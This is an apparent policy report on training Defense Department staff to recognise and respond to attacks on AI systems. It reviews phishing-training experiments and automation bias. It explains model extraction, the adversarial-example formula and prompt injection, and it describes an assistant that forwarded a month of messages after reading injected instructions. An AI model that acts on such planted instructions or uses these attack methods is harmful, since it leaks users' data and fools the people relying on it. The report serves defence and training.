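In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many inputs *x*₁, *x*₂, … *x*ₙ, records its answers *f*(*x*ᵢ), and trains a new model *g* to give the same ones. In the notation of ordinary training, the attacker adjusts *g* to minimise

Σ *L*(*g*(*x*ᵢ), *f*(*x*ᵢ))

where *L* measures how far apart the two answers are. The victim's answers take the place of labels that the attacker would otherwise have to pay for. Each query can look perfectly normal, so the sign to look for is an unusual number of them or a systematic pattern. Developers also use this method legitimately, under the name distillation, to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's Fable 5 screens prompts for attempts at it and either refuses them or passes them to a weaker model, according to *Behold Mythos!*.

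An adversary has little reason to copy a commercial model through GenAI.mil when it can buy access to the same model elsewhere. Models that DoD has trained on its own data are better targets. Someone with a close copy of the Army unit's vehicle classifier could test vehicle disguises against it for months without the unit knowing.

A rough substitute for the target model may not be good enough for practicing attacks. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker language models, and tried them on Claude Opus 4.5, where none succeeded. Nobody has shown that the same holds for image classifiers, but the result suggests why an attacker would bother to make a good copy.

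### Fooling a sensor

Ordinary training on clean data leaves models vulnerable to adversarial examples, such as altered pictures, so an attacker can fool a model without poisoning anything beforehand.

One simple method turns the training rule around. During training, engineers hold the picture fixed and shift the weights to make the error smaller. An attacker who has the model, or a good copy, holds the weights fixed and shifts the picture *x* to make the error larger:

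*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∂*L*/∂*x*)

The formula makes every pixel slightly lighter or darker, whichever increases the error. If *ε* is small, a person sees the same truck, but the model may label it as something else.

Researchers have worked on this problem for more than a decade, with discouraging results. Nasr and colleagues point out that others have regularly used variants of simple, known attacks to break defences published at leading conferences. Algorithms that need little computing power break these defences better than people do, whereas the team found that people did better against language models. In one defence that has held up to some extent, developers generate new adversarial examples throughout training and teach the model to read them correctly. The resulting model resists the kinds of change it trained on, but an attacker can try another kind.

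In most of these experiments, the attacker controls every pixel. An adversary trying to fool a drone can change only the truck, with paint, netting or panels, and the pattern has to work from different heights and angles and in different light. That makes the attack harder, and laboratory results for digital pictures cannot show how often it would succeed against a system like Maven. An analyst who sees the original picture may notice a strange pattern or a wrong label. A second sensor, such as radar, helps because a pattern made for a camera is unlikely to fool both.

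### Signs and first actions

The first actions below assume that the unit has told its staff where to report. "User" means the person working with the assistant.

| Attack | Visible sign, if any | Person placed to see it | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection that triggers an action | A request to approve something nobody asked for, or an unexplained sent message; often nothing | User, if the system asks for approval; otherwise an administrator who checks the logs | Refuse approval, stop using the assistant, keep the email or document, report |
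| Indirect injection that changes an answer | A summary or ranking that does not match its sources | User who checks the sources | Set the answer aside, keep the files, report |
| Direct injection | Prompts that try to override the assistant's rules or reach other people's records | Administrator | Suspend the session and find out what it opened |
| Jailbreak | Repeated rewording after a refusal, or a forbidden request dressed up as fiction | Administrator | Save the log and establish who used the account and why |
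| Data leakage through an assistant | A broken image or unexpected link; often nothing | Network defender | Block the destination and disconnect the assistant from sensitive files |
| Data leakage by pasting | Sensitive text in a tool not approved for it | User, before pressing Enter | Stop, or report at once what went where |
| Model extraction | Very many queries, or a systematic series of them | Administrator | Limit the account and save its query log |
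| Adversarial example | A label that does not fit the picture, or an odd pattern on the object | Analyst who sees the original picture | Correct the label, keep the picture, check another sensor, report |

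## Deciding who is taught what, and how often

An administrator who monitors query logs, an analyst who examines drone images and a captain who might paste a list of names into a free chatbot all need different training. To design a training programme, DoD has to group its people, decide what each group must be able to do, choose a form of training that can teach and test it, and set how often to repeat it. In 2026 the public argument was mostly about how often to repeat the training.

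### Five groups

Grouping people by what they can affect takes into account the damage each person could do or prevent. Rank and job title are easiest to use, but they don't show this. For example, a clerk who builds an agent on GenAI.mil makes a developer's decision about what it may read and send.

| Group | What its members can affect | Testable objective |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | What goes into an assistant, and whether anyone acts on its answers | Reports an assistant that acts on instructions found in a document within 15 minutes, and keeps the document |
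| Commanders | Who uses a system, for which tasks, and how the unit treats people who report problems | Told during an exercise that an assistant has sent mail nobody asked for, suspends that use, switches to a planned fallback and forwards the report the same day |
| Cyber staff | Accounts, permissions, logs and the authorization of systems | Given a day of an agent's logs, finds the action no user requested, traces it to the document behind it and cuts off the agent's access |
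| Developers and data staff | Training data, model files and the tools an agent can use | Given a contractor's batch of labelled pictures with planted errors, finds the pattern and holds the batch back before training starts |
| Buyers and testers | Contract terms, test sets and pass marks | Given a vendor's claim that no attack succeeds, secures the right to test the complete product with new attacks, and uses it before accepting the product |

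An instructor can watch someone succeed or fail at each of these. The time limits are examples, and DoD would have to set its own.

The training objective for ordinary users covers only attacks that leave a visible sign. The major whose AI assistant forwarded a month of fuel messages saw only a good summary, so learners could pass an exact copy of that case only by luck. A fair exercise shows the learner a request for approval, an unexplained item in the Sent folder or a summary that contradicts its source.

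Some people belong to two groups. A clerk who builds an agent needs the users' lesson and part of the developers' lesson, but a personnel database is unlikely to list that clerk as a developer. The portal can identify who builds agents, so DoD could have it withhold the agent-building tool until the user passes a short exercise in removing an agent's permissions.

DoD has had trouble with this kind of sorting before. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had not formally defined or identified its AI workforce. DoD has since made progress with its cyber specialists, but AI use has spread so far beyond them that even a complete list of specialists would now leave out most of the people an attacker can reach through an AI assistant.

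### The rules for cyber specialists

DoD already has a system for deciding what its cyber staff must know. The DoD 8140 rules consist of a directive on managing this workforce, an instruction on identifying and tracking it, and a manual on qualifications. The Department of the Air Force has its own manual based on all three. Under the DoD rules, a position gets a code for its work role, and whoever holds the position has to qualify at a basic, intermediate or advanced level. People can meet the foundational part of the qualification through approved education, certificates or training.

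Vincent reported that the AI training requirement Mark Gorak announced in November applies to 79 defined roles, three more than a year earlier. Gorak did not specify whether the training covers using AI or defending it. The rest of the talk suggests it includes at least some use of AI, since Gorak wants job candidates to use AI in a timed test on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence. The same range could test whether someone can find an unrequested action in an agent's logs, which would be better evidence of that skill than a certificate.

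DoD could add AI security to the 8140 system fairly quickly. According to the Department of War's *DoD 8140 Readiness Bulletin* (2025), the department revises its list of accepted qualifications twice a year. It also offers self-paced courses for eight roles, which count towards qualification up to the intermediate level. One course is for authorizing officials, so a lesson on prompt injection in it would reach the few people who can refuse to let an AI assistant connect to the mail system.

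However, the list's September 2025 edition applied to cybersecurity, information technology and the supporting roles that DoD calls cyber enablers, but not to the data and AI jobs in the wider framework, such as data steward and AI test specialist. A requirement that covered only the "cybersecurity" roles would therefore miss the people best placed to catch poisoned data.

DoD would also have trouble counting who had met a new requirement. In an April 2026 briefing, the Department of War (2026) said that the Army and Air Force expected to report their staff's qualifications manually. The Navy and Marine Corps were to use a shared data system, and Cyber Command had a different one. The annual count did not yet include contractors, although the department said it would add them soon.

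Staff shortages make all of this harder. Gorak said the department was short 24,000 people out of a cyber workforce of about 240,000, and had told a board of officials in August 2025 that about 10,000 cyber professionals leave every year. DoD therefore has to train roughly that many newcomers a year just to maintain coverage, and units short a tenth of their staff have to spare people for class.

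Even so, training specialists takes much less staff time than giving everyone the same training. If the figure of 240,000 refers to posts, about 216,000 people fill them. Training each of them for an eight-hour day would take about 1.7 million hours, the same as training every user of the portal for one hour. Specialists can change permissions and inspect logs, so their day of training arguably deserves at least equal priority.

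### What everyone is taught

The general course is the Cyber Awareness Challenge, which covers subjects such as phishing, identity protection and the handling of sensitive data. It usually takes about an hour, according to Stars and Stripes (2026).

The CIO owns and pays for the course, and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's IT, builds it. The services propose changes each February, an advisory group votes on them, and the new edition comes out around October. The course may therefore not cover an attack that becomes known in March until some 19 months later. A request for AI content in February 2026 could have led to a lesson by October, before the 18 December deadline in section 1515.

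The 2026 edition came out before Congress passed that section. The Department of War's published highlights mention new case studies, more test questions and updated software, but neither they nor the general description in DoD Cyber Exchange's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026* mention AI. Neither document is a full syllabus, so a case study could still cover AI.

Returning users can skip a module by answering questions on it correctly. This saves time, and Hegseth has strongly encouraged such options. But if DoD added a lesson on prompt injection to the phishing module, someone who knew about fake emails might answer the old questions correctly and never see the new lesson. The simplest remedy is to require everyone to take the AI lesson once before they can skip it.

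The U.S. Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026) requires every active-duty and reserve Marine to take a 45-minute online course by 31 December 2026. Marines take it only once, and later recruits have 12 months after entry-level training to complete it. Civilians are "highly encouraged" to take it. A spokesman told Task & Purpose (2026) that the course introduces AI concepts and uses, and includes interviews in which Marine experts discuss policy and operational use.

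The order's description of the course does not list any security content, although one stated aim is for graduates to continue "risk-informed experimentation". One provision works against security by allowing Marines who study on a personal device to use commercial AI tools for the practical exercises, which link to GenAI.mil and so need a government computer. The exercises are probably harmless, but they give Marines practice in doing military coursework with a chatbot on their own phones, which is close to the habit that leads a captain to paste in a list of names. Adding a warning about what must never go into such a tool would take about a minute.

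Graham reported that DoD is developing basic AI training. If that training covered security, it would be enough to meet the objective for ordinary users. It could consist of two scenes and the address where staff should report problems. In one scene, an assistant asks permission to send a strange message, and in the other, a hurried officer has sensitive data to format.

### The dispute over frequency

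Until 2026, all users of DoD's networks took the Cyber Awareness Challenge every year. Hegseth set out to change this in the Department of War's *Reduction of Mandatory Training Requirements to Restore Mission Focus* (2025), a memo of 30 September. The department would consolidate training that was not directly linked to warfighting, require it less often or eliminate it. Hegseth told the CIO to "relax the mandatory frequency" of cybersecurity training, without setting a new interval. The memo also relaxed the frequency of training on controlled unclassified information, the sensitive material that staff may put into GenAI.mil but not into a public chatbot. This change attracted less attention than the one to cybersecurity training, but may matter as much for preventing leaks.

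The Army acted first. Its *Amendment to Army Policy on Cybersecurity and Privacy Training Frequency* (2026), issued on 27 February by chief information officer Leonel Garciga, changed the training requirement from once a year to once every five years. The amendment took effect immediately and applied to civilians as well as soldiers. It made commanders responsible for assessing the risks to their own missions and training their units accordingly.

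#### The Army's reasons

Garciga's main argument was that the Army had "found no relational improvement difference in cybersecurity outcomes" between the yearly course and less burdensome forms of awareness, according to DefenseScoop's *Commanders now responsible for cybersecurity training after Army cuts online course requirement*. The article gives no figures for this finding and does not identify the outcomes the Army measured or the other forms of awareness. Even if the finding is right, it supports replacing the yearly course with an equally effective, lighter alternative, not letting soldiers go five years without either.

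A better argument was that commanders can respond faster. If intelligence detects a wave of phishing, a commander can order training at once, while a yearly course may not cover it for months. Retired Col. Sarah Cleveland, a former Air Force cyber officer who now works for the security company ExtraHop, agreed that threats change too fast for annual training and called it "crazy" to think otherwise. On social media, a cybersecurity specialist asked what the Army gained by making people repeat the same course every year.

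#### The critics

Retired Rear Adm. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called a five-year training interval unusual and probably a little riskier than expected for an agency under constant attack. He thought units already concerned with cyber matters might tailor their training well, but infantry and armour units would not, because they would spend any spare time on their primary mission. He and Cleveland both pointed out that commanders change jobs more often than every five years, and that a successor may care less about the subject.

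An expert quoted in Tech.co's *US DoD Will Cut Back on Mandatory Cybersecurity Training* went further, calling annual training "critical" and its removal "certain" to weaken the department's cybersecurity. The evidence does not justify that certainty. Montgomery was more careful and noted that online courses fail, however often they are given, if the people taking them are not interested.

Montgomery's objection about busy units is particularly convincing for AI. An armour commander may be able to explain a suspicious email, but few commanders could write a lesson on instructions hidden in documents. Garciga referred to a catalogue of resources, which an Army spokesman said included web courses on a joint training site. Commanders would need a centrally written ten-minute lesson on the new attack, so that they only had to schedule it.

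Urgent lessons also have to come through a channel that staff trust. Days after the war with Iran began, a message that appeared to come from US Cyber Command told troops to turn off location services and warned them about several apps. It spread through both official and unofficial military channels, but officials told DefenseScoop that the command had never sent it. Nobody has linked the message to an enemy, but a hostile "urgent AI security update" could spread the same way.

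#### The department's three-year interval

In April 2026 the department decided that service members would take cyber training every three years, while civilians and contractors would continue to take it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon eyes 3-year cyber training requirement, overriding new Army policy*. Aaron Bishop, the department's chief information security officer, said troops should focus on the mission rather than on "administrative overhead". Neither Bishop nor the Army would confirm that the Army would adopt the three-year schedule. Bishop said the CIO sets the standard but the services carry it out. The Army said it would align with the department's guidance once officials had finalized and issued it.

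The two policies also conflicted over Army civilians, who had to take the course every five years under the Army's amendment and every year under the department's memo. An anonymous Army veteran and cyber specialist told Stars and Stripes that the yearly requirement for civilians was the worst part of the change.

The Navy at first kept the annual rule. The U.S. Navy's *Fiscal Year 2026 Cybersecurity Awareness Challenge* (2026), issued on 15 April, gave sailors, civilians and contractors until 1 September to finish the course. Commanders had to achieve 100 per cent completion, and security managers had to disable the accounts of anyone who missed the deadline. On 31 August, the U.S. Navy's *Modification to NAVADMIN 084/26* (2026) changed the rule for military personnel with immediate effect. They now take the course when they first get network access and every three years after that.

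The Navy says it keeps civilians and contractors on the yearly schedule because the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires agencies to train users in security. But the department's December 2025 bulletin cited the same act as the reason military users had to take the course. The legal argument for treating the two groups differently is therefore unclear, and the security argument is weaker still, because a sailor and a civilian who share an office may use the same assistant to read the same supplier's bid.

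The Marine Corps moved much of its general military training from a one-year to a two-year cycle. Its order, *Update to Marine Corps Common Military Training Requirements* (2026), does not mention cybersecurity, but it forbids commanders to supplement the official material without approval from headquarters, so that training stays the same across the force. The Army's cybersecurity policy, by contrast, depends on commanders adapting the training to their units.

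### How long new content takes to arrive

Suppose DoD adds a lesson on AI to the course, everyone has to take the course every *T* years, and people's due dates are spread evenly. After *t* years, the share of people who have seen the new lesson is

share = *t* / *T*, for *t* up to *T*

and the mean wait is *T*/2.

| Interval | Share reached in the first year | Mean wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
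| One year | All | 6 months | 1 year |
| Three years | One third | 18 months | 3 years |
| Five years | One fifth | 30 months | 5 years |

This measures only who has seen the lesson, and some of those people will forget it. DoD produces a new edition every year, so a soldier on a five-year cycle sees one in five.

Training staff every five years instead of every three saves very little time. An hour-long course takes each person an average of 20 minutes a year on a three-year cycle and 12 minutes on a five-year cycle. The Army's five-year cycle therefore saves eight minutes per soldier per year, but adds a year to the average wait for the next course. Moving from annual training to a three-year cycle already saves 40 minutes per person per year.

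Assuming evenly spread dates is too optimistic for the next few years, because nearly everyone took the course recently. A sailor who met the Navy's deadline by finishing in August 2026 is not due again until August 2029. If DoD adds the AI lesson on the section 1515 deadline, that sailor will wait 32 months for it. Soldiers who were up to date when the Army changed its rule had taken the course between March 2025 and February 2026. On a five-year cycle, they are next due between March 2030 and February 2031, more than three years after the deadline. Even on a three-year cycle, they would not be due until 2028 or early 2029.

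In the first year after the deadline, the revised course would reach few service members except newcomers, who take it when they get their accounts. A recruit could learn about prompt injection years before their supervising sergeant does. Civilians and contractors on the yearly schedule would all have had the lesson by the end of that first year.

Army figures give a rough idea of the pace of training. The U.S. Army's *Army modernizes training for digital future* (2026) reports more than 114,000 course completions on a new training platform for 1.4 million users. The platform began hosting the cyber course on 23 March, about 19 weeks before the article appeared. If all users took the course once every five years, spread evenly, there would be about 104,000 completions in that time. A three-year cycle would produce 174,000 and a yearly one 522,000. The reported count is close to the five-year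 figure, but it is only weak evidence of how many soldiers took the cyber course, because it may include other courses and the platform was new.

DoD can avoid most of the delay by teaching the new lesson separately from the old course. The Marine Corps gave its people less than eight months to complete their one-time AI course, regardless of when their other training was due. If the department's planned basic training included a security lesson and had a similar deadline, nearly everyone could see the lesson by the end of 2027.

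Later updates could be short. An hour of training every third year and ten minutes in each of the two years between would average about 27 minutes a year. That is less than half the time the old annual course took, and everyone would still see new material within 12 months.

### Matching form and interval to the group

A fixed interval suits ordinary users because there are so many of them and their work with AI is fairly similar. It makes more sense to train the other groups when they gain the power to do damage. In the online debate over the Army's rule, a senior data operations warrant officer made the related suggestion of repeating the cyber course whenever people change duty stations, about every three or four years.

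| Group | Form | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Short scenarios, preferably in the portal itself | Before first access, then ten minutes a year |
| Commanders | An AI failure added to an exercise the unit already holds | Within three months of taking command |
| Cyber staff | Log search and response on a cyber range | On entering the role, then twice a year |
| Developers and data staff | Laboratory work with planted poison, unsafe model files and an agent with too many permissions | Before they get access to data or agent tools, and when the tools change |
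| Buyers and testers | A mock purchase in which the vendor's test results are misleading | Before their first AI purchase or test, then yearly |

Training commanders when they take over a unit would partly answer the objection about turnover, since every new commander would learn about the subject early. Adding the failure to an existing exercise also takes less of an infantry unit's time than a separate class, so the busy commander Montgomery describes has less reason to skip it.

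Practical exercises can be simple. According to Task & Purpose, Marines in an experiment some years ago got past an AI security camera by turning somersaults, walking behind a tree and crouching under a cardboard box. Testers who spent an afternoon trying similar tricks on a system before approving it would learn how it fails in conditions its developers did not anticipate.

The schedule for specialists is demanding for a workforce that is 24,000 people short. If DoD cannot deliver all of it, it should start with staff who can connect an agent to mail, files or payments, and let them do so only after they have passed the exercise. The Navy was prepared to disable the accounts of people who did not complete an hour-long awareness course, so a similar rule for much riskier permissions would not be unusually strict.

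## What experiments show about security training

Training is worth its cost only if it changes how people act. Most experiments that test this concern phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to get someone to click on a link, open a file or type in a password. Employers can send staff harmless imitations and record who clicks, so researchers can observe people during their ordinary work. There is much less evidence about attacks on AI systems.

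### Nearly 20,000 hospital employees

In 2023 UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre, sent its staff one simulated phishing email in each of eight months. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results for 19,789 employees, whom the hospital had randomly assigned to five groups. In one group, people who clicked the link saw only an error message. In the other four, they saw a training page. Two of these groups got advice to read, and two got an interactive exercise with questions. For each format, one group's page gave general training and the other's pointed out the warning signs in the email that had just fooled the employee.

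On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group, roughly 12 per cent of the time instead of 14. With so many employees, chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the choice of email made far more difference than the training did, as five of the ten emails illustrate:

| Subject of the email | Clicked, untrained group | Clicked, four trained groups |
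|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6 per cent | 1.5 to 2.4 per cent |
| Login account | 3.4 per cent | 1.0 to 1.3 per cent |
| Building evacuation | 11.7 per cent | 8.3 to 9.3 per cent |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4 per cent | 16.4 to 20.1 per cent |
| Vacation policy | 31.0 per cent | 29.9 to 32.0 per cent |

Switching from a fake login warning to a fake vacation policy would raise an attacker's success rate by much more than the training had lowered it. Over the eight months, 56 per cent of the staff clicked at least once. Hundreds fell for the eighth email after avoiding the first seven, so not having clicked before was poor evidence that someone did not need training.

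Few people took in the training material. Staff saw it only after clicking, more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 per cent of them. The completion rate was no lower for people who had seen the training before, so fatigue was probably not the cause. The 1.7 points therefore measure what an employer gains by offering such training, and someone who works through it might gain more.

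Ho and colleagues found some evidence of this. Employees who had completed an interactive exercise had 19 per cent lower odds of failing a later test than colleagues who had been offered one and not finished it. Each additional static page of advice an employee completed was associated with 18.5 per cent higher odds of failing. The researchers argue that the interactive exercise probably taught people something, because if careful people had simply been more likely to finish, those who finished the static pages should have done better too. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because the interactive exercise was harder to finish and so may have picked out more conscientious people. Employees had to answer every question to complete it, whereas they only had to press a button at the bottom of a static page.

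The hospital also requires a yearly security course with videos and quizzes, much like the Cyber Awareness Challenge. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. The course may have had no effect, or its effect may have lasted for years, since everyone in the comparison had taken it at some point. The second explanation is less likely, because earlier studies found that gains in security knowledge disappeared within one to five months.

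Under either explanation, repeating the same course sooner would have done little to reduce clicks. The Army has not published its comparison, so this is better public evidence for ending the yearly requirement. But it applies to repeated lessons about a familiar attack, not to a first lesson on prompt injection.

### A training page that may have done harm

In an earlier trial, the trained employees did worse. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,773 employees of a large company with logistics, finance, transport and IT businesses for 15 months from July 2019. The company sent each participant eight simulated phishing emails. Half of the participants saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as submitting a password, and the other half did not.

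The half with the training page clicked 3,593 times and took 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 3,087 clicks and 2,155 dangerous actions for the half without it. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43 per cent of respondents who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent took it as a sign that the company was protecting them from bad emails. A possible explanation for the difference is that these beliefs made some people less careful.

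This result applies to one voluntary page, and Lain and colleagues did not test compulsory training, but an AI course for DoD staff could have the same side effect. If a lesson tells staff that every tool on GenAI.mil is cleared for sensitive data and monitored by experts, a clerk could conclude that there is no need to check what the tools produce, even if both statements are true.

In the same trial, a short warning above suspicious emails reduced both clicks and dangerous actions. A longer warning that listed the reasons for suspicion worked no better. The group's later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found, according to Ho and colleagues, that embedded training slightly reduced failures, but no more than emails that simply warned people of the consequences of failing again. If most of the benefit comes from the reminder, a short, well-timed message on the screen may work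 as well as detailed instruction.

#### What the reports achieved

The company also gave about 21,000 employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. Staff kept using it at a steady rate for all 15 months. Lain and colleagues estimated from the speed of these reports that an attack on 100 people would produce 8 to 25 reports, and that one would very probably arrive within five minutes.

The second part of that estimate is a little optimistic. Around 10 per cent of reports arrived within five minutes. If reports are independent, the chance of at least one that early is

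1 − 0.9^25 ≈ 93 per cent

with 25 reports, but only 57 per cent with eight. Within half an hour, when 30 to 40 per cent of reports had arrived, an early warning was very likely in both cases.

Employees also reported real phishing emails 918 times in the last five months. By searching for similar messages, the researchers traced 252 large campaigns with 28,830 emails in total. Reports from a few employees could therefore have protected thousands of others if the company acted on them quickly.

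Reports were correct 68 per cent of the time on average, but this figure appears to include the simulated emails. Of 7,191 reports about real emails, 3,531 concerned harmless messages and 2,371 concerned spam or unwanted newsletters, so at most 18 per cent of these reports identified a serious threat. The company coped because an automatic filter sorted the reports first and left only about 1.5 a day for its IT staff.

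### Why other studies found larger effects

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 organisations for a year. The employees received continuing training and over 13,000 simulated phishing emails, and the rate of successful attacks halved within six months. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies of many kinds of security training and also found a clear overall benefit.

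Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. To compare studies that use different scales, Prümmer and colleagues express each effect as

*d* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *s*

where *m*₁ is the average score with training, *m*₀ the average without it, and *s* the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. For knowledge, attitudes and similar outcomes, *d* was 1.02. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person would then do better than about 85 per cent of untrained people. For behaviour, *d* was 0.36, which corresponds to about 64 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for behaviour ran from −0.09 to 0.80, so the true effect could be nothing at all or quite large.

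Prümmer and colleagues' conclusion that current training shows a "clear inability" to change behaviour is too firm, given an interval that reaches 0.80. The interval does show that a good quiz score is weak evidence of safer behaviour, yet most of the studies relied on such measures. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs* reports that 48 studies measured knowledge, intentions or attitudes, while 33 measured behaviour, and some of those 33 simply asked participants what they did.

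Results also depend on when people are tested, and scores are highest straight after a lesson. In some of the studies that Ho and colleagues reviewed, quiz scores had returned to their starting level after four or five months, and in one study the improvement had gone after a month. A test at the end of a DoD course could therefore overstate what soldiers will remember a few months later.

The form of training and the setting also affect the results. Laboratory volunteers have set aside time to learn, and in one study they spent 15 minutes on the material. At the hospital, people who wanted to get back to work closed the training page. This difference probably explains part of the gap between the promising early experiments and the disappointing workplace trials. It is also a reason to use exercises that people have to finish before they get access to a tool.

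The halved rate in Tóth's study is also hard to interpret because it is a change over time, which can have several causes. At the hospital, click rates for different emails varied from under 2 to more than 30 per cent. If an organisation sent hard-to-spot emails in January and obvious ones in July, its click rate would fall sharply even if staff had learned nothing. This may not have happened in Tóth's study, but only a comparison with an untrained group that received the same emails at the same time could rule it out.

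Comparing trained with untrained staff can also mislead if managers chose who got the training. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) points out that employees often receive training because they have behaved riskily, so they may click on more phishing links than their colleagues even if the training helped them. Random assignment avoids this problem, and the workplace trials that used it found harm, no difference or a small benefit. DoD should therefore count on at most a small benefit from phishing training as employers usually deliver it.

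### Many clicks, many reports

Suppose training reduces each person's chance of falling for an attack from 10 to 8 per cent. This is slightly more than the hospital achieved. If an attacker reaches *n* people, needs only one of them to fail, and each decides independently with the same probability *p*, the attacker's chance of success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The same formula gives the chance of at least one report if each person reports the attack with a probability of 10 per cent.

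| People reached | At least one fails, before training | At least one fails, after training | At least one reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41 per cent | 34 per cent | 41 per cent |
| 20 | 88 per cent | 81 per cent | 88 per cent |
| 100 | 99.997 per cent | 99.98 per cent | 99.997 per cent |

With 100 targets, the attacker will almost certainly succeed whether or not the staff have been trained. But at least one person will almost certainly report the attack, even though nine in ten stay silent. An organisation that can react within minutes therefore gains more from making reporting easy than from reducing clicks by a fifth.

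The assumptions matter because people do not all have the same chance of clicking, and a very persuasive email raises everyone's chance at once. A weak one lowers it, but even the hospital's least successful email, which fooled 1.8 per cent, would have fooled at least one person about 84 per cent of the time if sent to 100 people. A report may also come too late. If the first person to click gives away an administrator's password, a report ten minutes later limits the damage but does not prevent it.

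This pessimism about training applies only when one success is enough for the attacker. When each mistake adds to the harm, cutting the error rate from 10 to 8 per cent removes a fifth of the harm. If 1,000 officers are tempted to paste a list of names into a public chatbot, that cut reduces the number of leaks from 100 to 80. Training also helps more when an attack has few targets. With five targets, it lowers the attacker's chance of success by seven percentage points, which is a useful gain for an hour's work.

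### Can people notice an attack on an AI system?

A few experiments have tested whether people notice attacks that resemble those on AI systems, and people have mostly done poorly. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 39 people each completed six web tasks on copies of real sites with traps added. One trap was a privacy notice with hidden commands for the reader, or an AI agent, to hand over sensitive data. Thirty-eight of the 39 people accepted the notice.

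Few people read privacy notices anywhere, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. The participants were also doing the tasks themselves rather than supervising an agent, so the result cannot show how often a supervisor would intervene. It does suggest that people are unlikely to come across a hidden instruction by chance. After the tasks, participants were about as willing as before to let an AI agent do such work.

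People can also miss an attack even when they can see its output. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked 30 professional software developers, 12 of them security experts, to write three short programs. Some used an assistant similar to ChatGPT, some used a code-completion tool, and some used no AI. The researchers had poisoned both tools to suggest insecure code. Developers with the ChatGPT-like assistant accepted the poisoned code in 70 to 90 per cent of cases.

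The experiment was small, so the percentages could easily differ in another group. But the participants were professionals, and the flawed code was on their screens in a language they could read. An ordinary user who reads a subtly wrong summary of 40 emails has a harder task, because the evidence of the error is in the emails, not the summary. Oh et al. recommend education as a remedy but did not test it.

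A much larger experiment, done before chatbots were common, suggests another reason why attacks go unreported. In *Hacking in the Blind* (2016), 987 people completed an online task while the researchers' software manipulated the interface. In their written comments, none of the participants attributed the changes they saw to an attack. The researchers concluded that users are accustomed to software faults. Staff who use language models are similarly accustomed to odd answers, so they may mistake even a visible sign of an attack for an ordinary error. To help, a lesson on AI security has to teach staff to report unexplained faults whether or not they suspect an attacker.

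Drone operators have an advantage that these participants lacked. In GPS spoofing, an attacker transmits false satellite signals so that a drone miscalculates its position. In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (2019), Zhu, Cummings and colleagues built a simulated control station to test a way for operators to help detect spoofing. The operator compares what the camera shows with where the drone is supposed to be. If the map shows a bridge and the camera shows a car park, the operator can tell that something is wrong without understanding satellite signals.

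The method depends on a second source that the attacker has not altered. An analyst who can open the original drone picture also has such a source, as does a logistics officer who can compare an AI ranking with the bids themselves. The major with the good summary and the stolen fuel messages had no second source to check. Teaching staff to check a particular source is therefore more promising than teaching them to be alert.

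### Trusting a machine too readily

A second source helps only if people consult it and are prepared to overrule the machine. Psychologists call relying too much on automated advice "automation bias". A person can follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine gave no alert. A major who misses a deadline because an AI assistant left it out of a summary makes the second kind of mistake.

#### An experiment in nine countries

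Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a military setting. They tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, France, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with seven or ten seconds for each. They then received advice and could change their answer.

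The researchers randomly varied three things: whether the advice came from an AI system or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether the advice was right. In some rounds, participants received no advice. Across the whole sample, participants were especially likely to change their answer when they believed the adviser was well tested.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people's reliance on AI did not fall steadily as their knowledge of it rose. The pattern resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident and those who know more judge better. A 45-minute introductory lesson on what AI can do might therefore give beginners confidence without the ability to spot errors. The experiment did not test any course, so this is only a possibility. DoD could check for it by giving learners some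 wrong AI advice before and after the lesson.

#### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025 researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy, most of whom will become Army officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In rounds where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians did so 9.0 per cent of the time.

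These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right, so nobody could make that mistake. When Kahn and colleagues counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task, they estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while civilians switched at almost the same rate for both.

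The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the gap, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, which selects its students, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar. Their knowledge of AI is also a doubtful explanation, because participants' background in AI did not significantly predict their errors once the analysis controlled for group. The result is encouraging about future officers but is weak evidence that any particular course works.

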